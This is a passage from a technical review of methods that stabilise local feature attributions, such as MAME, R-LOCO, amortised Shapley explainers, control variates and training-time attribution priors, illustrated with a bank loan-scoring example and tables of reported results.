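The best average weight is still v/(v + τ²), where τ² is now the average squared distance between the true scores and m(x). A target closer to the true scores lowers the error and makes it safer to pull attributions more strongly toward it.

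With one vector, τ² in that example is 0.0475, so at a noise variance of 0.07 the lowest possible average error is 0.028. With a separate vector for each kind of input, τ² would be zero, and the only remaining error would come from noise in the vectors themselves. If a reference set of 200 inputs, each explained once, contains ten rare ones, their average has a variance of 0.07/10 = 0.007. However, it is difficult to tell which kind an input belongs to.

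### Pulling explanations toward one another

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, do without a target computed in advance. Their method, MAME, fits the local surrogates of all inputs at once and penalises differences between pairs of explanations. In the notation used here, it minimises

Σᵢ [Σₖ πᵢₖ (yᵢₖ − βᵢᵀzᵢₖ)² + γ‖βᵢ‖₁] + κ Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖βᵢ − βⱼ‖

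where k runs over the perturbation samples of input i. The first term is LIME's weighted error and the second is a sparsity penalty. The third adds up the distances between explanations, with weights wᵢⱼ that determine which pairs attract each other. Because these distances are not squared, two explanations become exactly equal once κ is high enough, much as a penalty on absolute values makes scores exactly zero.

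Take three applicants with a recent default, whose fresh estimates for that feature are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.02. Let s be 150 for each, give every pair a weight of 1 and leave out the sparsity penalty:

| κ | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 | Applicant 3 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 28 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

At first the highest score falls and the lowest rises, while the middle one doesn't change because the pulls from its two neighbours cancel. The first two applicants' scores merge at κ = 15, and all three merge at κ = 28, at the average of their fresh estimates.

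Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues proved that the distance between two linked explanations never grows from one level to the next, so explanations that have merged stay merged. The merges therefore form a tree whose leaves are ordinary LIME explanations and whose root is one explanation for the whole dataset. Each level in between divides the inputs into groups. To build the tree quickly, the algorithm raises κ by a small percentage at a time and makes a single update at each value. It then refits each group without the penalty on differences. This refit matters for the third applicant, whose score at κ = 15 has risen from 0.02 to 0.12 even though no explanations have merged.

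The penalty's effect depends largely on which inputs are linked. In the experiments, the researchers sorted the inputs by the model's output and linked only neighbours in that list. Two applicants may have the same estimated risk for different reasons, one because of a default and the other because of a low income, but the penalty would still pull their explanations together. Users who know which inputs belong together can supply their own links.

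The researchers compared MAME with a two-step method that first finishes all the LIME explanations bᵢ and then clusters them, by minimising

Σᵢ ‖βᵢ − bᵢ‖² + κ Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ ‖βᵢ − βⱼ‖

The two-step version treats every finished score as equally reliable. In the joint version, an explanation moves less when its samples contain more information about it. This difference could matter a great deal in the experiments, which used only ten perturbation samples per input.

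They ranked the features by each method's explanations and computed Kendall's rank correlation with a random forest's own importance ranking:

| Dataset | LIME | Two-step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG (fuel consumption) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Retention (employees) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Waveform (signal types) | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| ATIS (airline queries) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

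MAME does better than the two-step method on four datasets, by 0.01 to 0.06, and worse on Waveform, by 0.24. The table measures agreement with a global ranking, so it is weak evidence about individual explanations. To test those more directly, the researchers explained each held-out input with the explanation of its nearest training input and measured how well that surrogate reproduced a neural network's output. With few groups, MAME did better than the two-step method on the four classification datasets and about equally well on Auto MPG.

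They also recruited 30 data scientists, ten per method, who saw four group explanations of a loan model and then guessed its predictions for ten applicants. With MAME, the average squared error was 0.036, so a typical guess was off by about 19 percentage points. Participants found the most similar group in seven cases out of ten with MAME, and in fewer than three out of ten with either the two-step method or LIME's submodular pick. However, each method defined its own groups, and some sets of groups may be easier to tell apart.

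### Giving a whole region the same explanation

*Regional Explanations* starts from a fault in Shapley values that more sampling can't fix. In its simplest test, six independent features vary uniformly between −1 and 1. The model's output is X₁ + X₂ if X₆ is zero or less, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. When X₆ is negative, the model doesn't use X₃, yet the Shapley value of X₃ is not zero. Shapley values average over every order in which the features can be revealed. In half of these orders, X₃ is revealed while X₆ could still have either sign, which shifts the expected output by X₃/2. Averaging over all orders gives X₃ a score of X₃/4 and X₁ a score of 3X₁/4. With X₁ = 0.2 and X₃ = 0.9, the unused X₃ gets 0.225, more than the 0.15 for X₁, which the model does use.

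These scores are defensible because X₃ is informative to someone who does not yet know X₆. But an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused the loan does not need a formula that the model applies to other people.

The researchers made 50 runs using three models of this kind. They left out the features that switch between formulas, then checked what share of the features in use appeared among each method's top-ranked features. LOCO (Leave Out COvariates) is a global measure, described below. The last column shows the share expected from picking features at random.

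| Model within each region | R-LOCO | LIME | Local Shapley values | LOCO | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two features | 97% | 53% | 41% | 50% | 40% |
| Sum with squares and square roots | 86% | 43% | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| Products of features | 67% | 44% | 44% | 50% | 50% |

The figures for Shapley values look too low. If used features score 3X/4 and unused ones X/4, exact Shapley values should pick the right features about 80% of the time in the first model. The reported 41% is barely better than chance, and the definition of the Shapley value does not explain it. The derivation proves that Shapley values can credit locally irrelevant features, but the size of the problem needs an independent check. For LIME, the paper relies on experiments, and a similar proof is still in progress.

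R-LOCO, the paper's alternative, works as follows:

1. Train a model with all the features, and one more for each feature left out.
2. For each input, score a feature by how much worse the prediction becomes without it.
3. Group inputs that have similar scores.
4. Average the scores in each group, and give a new input the averages of the group closest to it.

LOCO averages over the whole dataset instead of within groups. In the terms used here, R-LOCO puts a weight of 1 on a regional vector. It needs only a table of inputs and outputs, and doesn't query the model for a new explanation. On a California housing dataset, it took 34 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to produce its explanations, compared with 35 seconds for LIME and 21 for SHAP. Step 4 requires some care because the paper's formula sums the distances to a group's members without dividing by their number, which favours small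 groups.

The success rates depend on how the inputs are grouped. When the researchers supplied the correct groups, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 94%. When they grouped inputs by feature values instead of importance scores, the rates were 89%, 74% and 65%. They proved that if a group lies entirely inside one region, its scores depend only on that region's formula. Including inputs from outside the region biases the scores in proportion to those inputs' share of the group.

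The scores also have no sign. The paper gives the counterexample of a model that outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative. Leaving out a feature causes the same squared error in both regions, so R-LOCO cannot separate them. The earlier example of existing debt and steady jobs has the same structure. Adding signed differences to the scores before grouping would separate such cases.

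On real data, the researchers set the top-ranked features to zero and measured the change in the model's error. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On the California data it did best for the first three features, but then a rival regional method was slightly ahead. This test favours R-LOCO because its scores estimate changes in prediction error, while LIME and SHAP estimate changes in the model's output.

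Other recent methods use regions differently. *ExplainReduce* (2025) selects a small subset of already fitted local surrogates to represent the full set, and reports comparable fidelity and stability. Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, look for a neighbourhood in which the model or the data behave consistently, then measure importance there over many nearly optimal models instead of one. Gajewski and colleagues instead measure how much fixing a feature reduces the variance of the output near the input. When BayLIME's prior averages explanations of similar inputs, it is also a regional target, though with a weight below 1.

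### Learning the target from the input

A neural network can replace the groups with a target that changes gradually from input to input. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to predict an input's attribution, using noisy attributions that take little compute as training data. "Amortisation" here means training the network once and spreading that computation over many explanations.

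It may seem that the network would learn the noise. If the noise averages to zero for every input, however, the expected training error splits into two parts:

E‖m(x) − b‖² = E‖m(x) − β‖² + E‖b − β‖²

The second part is the variance of the noisy attributions, which training cannot change. Minimising the total therefore leads to the same function as training on exact scores, although noisier data slow the training. A systematic error does not cancel, so the network learns it along with the scores. Covert and colleagues confirmed this with SGD-Shapley, a biased estimator that gave poor results.

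The same equation shows how amortisation relates to a global vector. A network that could output only one constant vector would learn the signed mean, μ, and one with a constant for each region would learn regional averages. A more flexible network in effect averages over inputs similar to the one it is explaining, so its output acts as a prior mean that varies with the input. But if it is flexible enough to memorise each noisy attribution, the noise does not average out.

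In the main experiment, Covert and colleagues explained an image classifier on photographs divided into 196 patches. They treated Kernel SHAP with a million samples as the truth and trained networks on much noisier attributions, the noisiest from only 512 samples per photograph. The networks were about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, roughly ten times as many as the training attributions used. They also worked well on new photographs. With the same total computation, including training, amortisation had lower error than Kernel SHAP for datasets of 250 to 10,000 photographs. LIME was harder to amortise because the scale of its scores varies between inputs, but the network still improved on the noisy attributions.

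Explaining 10,000 photographs with 512 samples each takes 5.1 million runs of the model, which is similar to the 6 million for the global vector's reference set in the InterpretDL tutorial.

Later work applies the idea to other models and purposes. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) trains one explainer for all inputs of a neural operator, a network that maps one function to another. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses amortisation to compare definitions of the Shapley value under identical conditions, so that differences between sampling algorithms don't distort the results.

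An amortised explainer can still fail on individual inputs. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) show a restaurant review that a language model classified as negative. Their amortised explainer missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than".

Their remedy has two parts. To find inputs on which the explainer is likely to fail, they either train it 20 times with different seeds and measure the disagreement, or train a second network to predict its error. For the least certain inputs, they then compute a fresh explanation b and blend it with the network's output m. They sort inputs into ranges of uncertainty and calculate one weight for each range from calibration data, using a second independent explanation b′:

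ω = Σ (b − b′)ᵀ(b − m) / Σ ‖b − m‖²

Since the noise in b and b′ is independent, the numerator averages v and the denominator averages v + τ², where τ² is the network's squared error in that range. The formula therefore gives the best average weight separately for inputs on which the network is more reliable and those on which it is less reliable. Unlike other attribution methods, this one uses both variances to set the pull.

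On two tabular and two text datasets, the uncertainty measures found many of the failures. For the half of the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, the squared error was below 0.003 on census data, compared with an average of 0.014, and below 0.07 on restaurant reviews, compared with 0.11. Blending also did better than replacing the network's output with the fresh explanation. On two datasets the fresh explanations were less accurate than the network's, so replacing increased the error, while blending still reduced it. After blending for only 20% of the restaurant reviews, the worst 4% of explanations had a better rank correlation with the accurate ones than the worst 10% had before.

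### Reducing noise without a target

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, do not pull the scores toward anything. Their method, ControlSHAP, approximates the model near the input by a linear or quadratic function, whose Shapley values a formula gives. It then estimates the Shapley values of both the model and the approximation from the same random subsets of features. Since the method knows the right answer for the approximation, it can calculate how far off that estimate was and correct the other one:

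corrected score = Â − c(B̂ − B)

Here Â is the estimate for the model, B̂ is the estimate for the approximation, and B is the approximation's known value. If a run gives a recent default a score of 0.42 in the bank's model and 0.38 in the approximation, where the true score is 0.31, the approximation's estimate is 0.07 too high. With c = 1, subtracting 0.07 from the model's estimate gives a corrected score of 0.35.

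With the best c, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, even if B is far from the applicant's true score. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best c is zero and the estimate does not change. A poor approximation therefore brings little benefit, but it does not add bias as a poor target does.

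Goldwasser and Hooker explained 40 inputs from each of five datasets 50 times, with 1,000 subsets per run. They tested four versions, combining two sampling algorithms with two ways of filling in missing features. The table gives the range of variance reductions for two of the datasets:

| Model | German credit | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 83% to 94% | 3% to 71% |
| Neural network | 55% to 87% | −1% to 61% |
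| Random forest | 14% to 24% | 2% to 7% |

For logistic regression and neural networks, at least one version more than halved the variance on every dataset. The gains were small for random forests because their output changes in steps, which a smooth approximation follows poorly. A bank that uses decision trees would therefore benefit less. Estimating c from the data could introduce some bias, but the sum of the scores showed no sign of it.

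The global vector μ cannot replace the approximation in LIME. If we subtract μ's predictions from the outputs, fit without a penalty and add μ back, we get exactly the original scores, because linear regression already fits any linear function perfectly. The same is true of Kernel SHAP. In both methods, μ can reduce noise only by adding bias.

A non-linear approximation can reduce error more than a linear one. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit decision trees to the model's outputs for one input, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, and use further samples to estimate what the trees missed. To keep the result unbiased, they never correct a set of trees with the samples used to fit it. On eight datasets, with 40 samples per feature, the average error was 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. Reusing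 the same samples for both steps moved the scores toward those of the trees and typically made the error 1.8 times as large.

But with few samples, the trees did worse than Kernel SHAP. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) warns that flexible approximations in general can have this problem. One simpler option is to draw each subset of features together with its complement, which is one of several sampling schemes that *ShaplEIG* (2026) reviews. Another is GLIME's change to how LIME samples.

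### Comparing the targets

The rare input with true scores of (0, 1) shows how the approaches differ:

| Approach | Source of bias | Model queries for a new explanation | Scores for the rare input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global vector | Distance from the dataset average | A few hundred | (0.57, 0.43) at a weight of 0.6 |
| Joint fitting (MAME) | Distance from linked inputs | None if the nearest training input's explanation is reused | Correct if its group contains only rare inputs |
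| Region (R-LOCO) | Inputs in the wrong group | None | Near (0, 1) in the right group, near (1, 0) in the wrong one |
| Learned function | Errors of the network | None, or a small number for a blend | Correct if training included enough similar inputs |
| Control variates | Negligible | As many as before, or fewer for the same noise | (0, 1) on average, but noisier |

R-LOCO measures importance on a different scale, so its entry refers to the ranking. The approaches that need no new queries are the riskiest for an input unlike any in the reference data, because they gather no new evidence that could correct the target. Blending restores that evidence, but only if the uncertainty measure flags the input as unusual.

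Users can combine control variates with a target, as long as they recalculate the weight. With v = 0.04 and τ² = 0.01, the best weight on the target is 0.8. If a control variate cuts the noise variance v by 85%, to 0.006, the best weight falls to about 0.38, and the average squared error is 0.0038. Keeping the weight at 0.8 would give an error of 0.0066, which is worse than the 0.0060 from using the control variate alone.

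## What changes when the penalty is applied to the model instead of the explanation?

Every method so far keeps the model fixed and changes only the estimate of its attributions. A developer who can still train the model can instead add the penalty to the training loss. Training then adjusts the model so that its attributions stay close to the global vector.

### The two objectives

The explanation-time objective, derived earlier, is

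β̂ = the β that minimises Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − βᵀzᵢ)² + λ‖β − μ‖²

The training-time objective is

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), tᵢ) + λ Σᵢ ‖β(xᵢ; θ) − μ‖₁

θ stands for the model's parameters, f for its output, tᵢ for the known outcome of training example i, and L for the prediction error. β(xᵢ; θ) is the attribution a chosen method gives for example i, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences.

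| | Explanation time | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| What the optimiser adjusts | The scores for one input | The model's parameters |
| What it fits | The model's outputs on altered copies of the input | The known outcomes in the training data |
| What a stronger pull costs | Scores that may no longer describe the model | Predictions that may no longer fit the outcomes |

Suppose income and savings rise and fall together in the bank's training data. A model that uses only income then fits the data as well as one that uses only savings. If μ gives savings the higher score, the penalty favours the model that uses savings. The two models would predict different risks for a later applicant with a high income and no savings.

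When the penalty is applied to the model, μ partly determines what the model does. In the similar-looking earlier example of two image patches that were always on or off together, the model already treated each patch in some definite way, and μ was used only to guess what that was.

### An attribution method for use during training

Training takes many thousands of steps, so fitting a LIME surrogate with thousands of samples for every example at every step would take far too long. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, introduced a cheaper method called expected gradients. It picks a random reference input x′ from the training data and a random point on the straight line between x′ and the input x. At that point it measures how fast the output changes with feature j, and multiplies the result by the difference between x and x′ in that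 feature:

βⱼ(x) = average of (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xⱼ

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. A reliable attribution for a finished model takes about 200 such draws. During training, Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example at each step can be enough, because the noise averages out over the steps.

These scores sum to the gap between the model's output for x and its average output, so training that changes their sum also changes that gap. The applicant with a recent default has scores of 0.35 for the default and 0.05 for income. If the model has no other features, the applicant's estimated risk is 0.40 above average. If training moved the scores to their global values of 0.02 and 0.20, the estimated risk would be only 0.22 above average. Pulling the scores at explanation time could produce the same two values without changing the estimated risk.

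The sum also limits how closely a useful model can match μ. If every applicant had the same scores, signs included, every applicant would have the same estimated risk. To avoid this, either λ must be low enough to let scores differ, or the penalty must apply only to the sizes of the scores.

### Learning the importance vector from descriptions

A developer rarely knows the right μ before training. *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* (Weinberger, Janizek and Lee, 2019) learns it alongside the model, using descriptions of the features. For a gene, the description might include how many other genes it interacts with and whether it regulates them. A second, small network g turns each gene's description into an importance score, and these scores replace a fixed μ in the training loss. Training alternates between one step for the main network and one for g. Because g receives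 only gene descriptions and no patient data, all patients share the same target.

In a synthetic test, two features determined the class and 50 to 1,000 others were noise. The researchers trained on 200 points and described each feature by its mean and standard deviation. The networks with the learned prior lost far less accuracy as the number of noise features grew. The test favours this method because the useful features came from a different distribution, so their means and standard deviations could identify them.

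The two medical tests are harder. In one, the network predicted the level of a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease from the activity of 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. In the other, it predicted how the tumours of 217 leukaemia patients would respond to a drug. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, averaged over five splits.

| Training method | Alzheimer's protein | Leukaemia drug |
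|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.78 | 0.938 |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the network's weights | 0.74 | 0.838 |
| Gene descriptions as extra inputs | 1.06 | 1.158 |
| Learned prior, random descriptions | 0.82 | 0.915 |
| Learned prior, real descriptions | 0.67 | 0.786 |

With real descriptions, the error fell by 14% on the Alzheimer's data and 16% on the leukaemia data. Random descriptions, which serve the same purpose as a shuffled μ, gave little or no improvement, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter. But an ordinary penalty on the network's weights achieved about a third of the gain on the Alzheimer's data and two-thirds on the leukaemia data. The Alzheimer's gain of 0.11 is also smaller than the standard error of either figure (0.15 and 0.13). Comparing the methods split by split would be a more sensitive test.

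Examining the learned function g can also show why a gene has a high score. On the leukaemia data, the main reason was the number of genes its activity is linked to, a factor that biologists already suspected of playing a part in cancer.

### Penalties that need no target

Weinberger and colleagues cite an earlier gene-expression result as support for using a global target. They describe it as better generalisation from keeping local attributions close to importance values computed in advance. The gene-expression experiment that Erion and colleagues report works differently, and sets no target value for any gene. Its penalty is

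Σⱼₖ Wⱼₖ (μⱼ − μₖ)²

where μⱼ is gene j's mean absolute attribution over the dataset and Wⱼₖ is the strength of the known link between genes j and k. The penalty pushes linked genes toward equal global importance, whatever that importance is. Since it involves only averages, it also leaves attributions free to differ between patients.

The network predicted how leukaemia patients' tumours would respond to 145 drugs, and the researchers tested it on patients outside the training data. Over ten retrainings, it explained significantly more of the variation in response than a network without the penalty (p = 0.002). When the links were placed at random, the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). This is good evidence that knowledge about features can improve a model through its attributions, but the experiment did not test pulling each attribution toward μ.

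*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2020) presents ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), which trains a model to be closer to linear around each input. At each training step, ExpO samples points around an input, fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs there, and adds the surrogate's mean squared error to the loss. This penalty does not favour any feature over another, so the model can learn whatever local coefficients suit the data.

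On seven regression datasets, ExpO reduced the error of LIME's surrogates by at least about 25%, usually with no loss of model accuracy. On the Boston house-price data, the surrogate's error fell from 0.14 to 0.057, while the model's own error was 0.14 without ExpO and 0.15 with it. A better fit also reduces the need for a global prior. BayLIME's pull toward its prior weakens as the surrogate's fit improves, so on the Boston data it would be about 2.5 times weaker for the same prior precision λ_B.

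### Does the model change, or only its attributions?

A lower test error proves that the predictions changed, but not that the model now relies on the features the penalty favours, because the network might satisfy the penalty in some other way. In Erion and colleagues' image experiments, for example, a network could shrink the penalty by scaling all its attributions toward zero without changing its predictions, so they rescaled the attributions before computing the penalty.

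Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested for this problem by training with one attribution method and checking with others. They trained a language model to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and penalised attributions that differed from the words people had marked as the reason for the label, so each sentence had its own target. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) also argues for separate targets over one list of words for all texts, because a word can matter in one text and not in another.

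The table shows the agreement between each method's scores and the marked words, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Top-layer attention uses only the weights with which the last layer combines words, while attention rollout combines such weights across all layers. Neither model's training used the other three methods.

| Method used for checking | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Penalty on rollout, held near its minimum |
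|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Penalising top-layer attention more than doubled the agreement for that attribution method but barely changed it for most others. The model had adjusted its last layer, while the lower layers kept using other words. It still classified reviews from other sources slightly better on average, partly because fewer training runs went badly. Greater reliance on the marked words therefore can't explain the improvement.

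Adding the rollout penalty to the loss in the usual way barely changed the attributions from any method, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by classification performance. When they instead required the penalty to stay near its lowest possible value, the attributions from all five methods changed. The model relied more on the marked words, but its F1 score, a measure of classification quality, fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points on the five test datasets.

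This is a warning for training-time methods in general, but it doesn't show that Deep Attribution Priors fail the same way. Expected gradients depend on the whole network and must sum to a change in its output, so a penalty on them is harder to satisfy by adjusting one layer. Checking the trained networks with LIME or Kernel SHAP would show how far the change extends.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) included both methods in a similar check on image networks. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added a shortcut that predicted the label, such as a coloured square in one corner. They then penalised gradient-based attributions that fell outside the clothing or did not match its outline. These penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer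 predicted the label, accuracy was at most 1.6 points higher on average than without the penalties. Even this figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the same test.

Attributions changed most when computed with methods related to the one used in training, and less consistently with LIME and SHAP. Training on images that showed only the clothing worked better than either penalty, raising average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This removes the shortcut from the training data instead of training the network to give it a low score.

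Combining these approaches can change both a model and its attributions, but by different amounts. When a coloured square matched the label 95% of the time, the network came to rely less on the square and more on the clothing. Its attributions also shifted toward the clothing but became less faithful, which the researchers tested by altering parts of the image and measuring the effect on the output. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the attributions had moved further than the network's behaviour. An older study of medical images, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), likewise found no strong link between how well training corrected the attributions and how well the model generalised.

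However, the penalty can also change the model's predictions substantially. In the journal version of the attribution-priors paper, Erion, Janizek and Sturmfels report that penalising differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions made an image network more than twice as accurate on very noisy images, but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that the problem is penalising unfaithful attributions. They find the important regions of an image by running the network on different combinations of regions, then train it to rely on the matching regions when the image is flipped or rotated. Accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another, while accuracy on the original images fell by at most 0.30. In a separate test, deletion and insertion scores improved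 by more than half. Those scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they measure the network's outputs on partial images, which the training also uses. The accuracy gains are more independent evidence, but they are small.

### When closeness to μ is faithful

An attribution close to μ can therefore have different causes. If the bank trained its model toward μ and the training worked, the model treats applicants alike, and an accurate attribution will be close to μ. If the bank penalised only the explanation, the scores may be close to μ because of the estimator.

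To tell these cases apart, an auditor can compute explanations for a sample of applicants without the pull toward μ, using many perturbation samples and an attribution method that played no part in training. If the scores are still close to μ, the closeness is probably a property of the model. If they spread out, the closeness came from the pull or from the attribution method used in the training penalty.

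The bank could also combine the two approaches. Suppose training reduced the heterogeneity τ² from 0.01 to 0.0025. With a noise variance v of 0.04, the best weight on μ for later explanations would rise from 0.80 to 0.94. The bank should measure τ² with an independent method here too, because the penalised method may understate how differently the model treats applicants.

A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. A model trained toward μ might give little weight to a recent default and approve a loan mainly because of the applicant's income. An attribution that ranked income first would be correct, but the model would have underestimated the risk. The bank can detect this error by comparing predicted and actual repayment among applicants with a recent default. It cannot use repayment records to detect a distorted explanation of an unchanged model, because the distortion does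 not affect the predictions.
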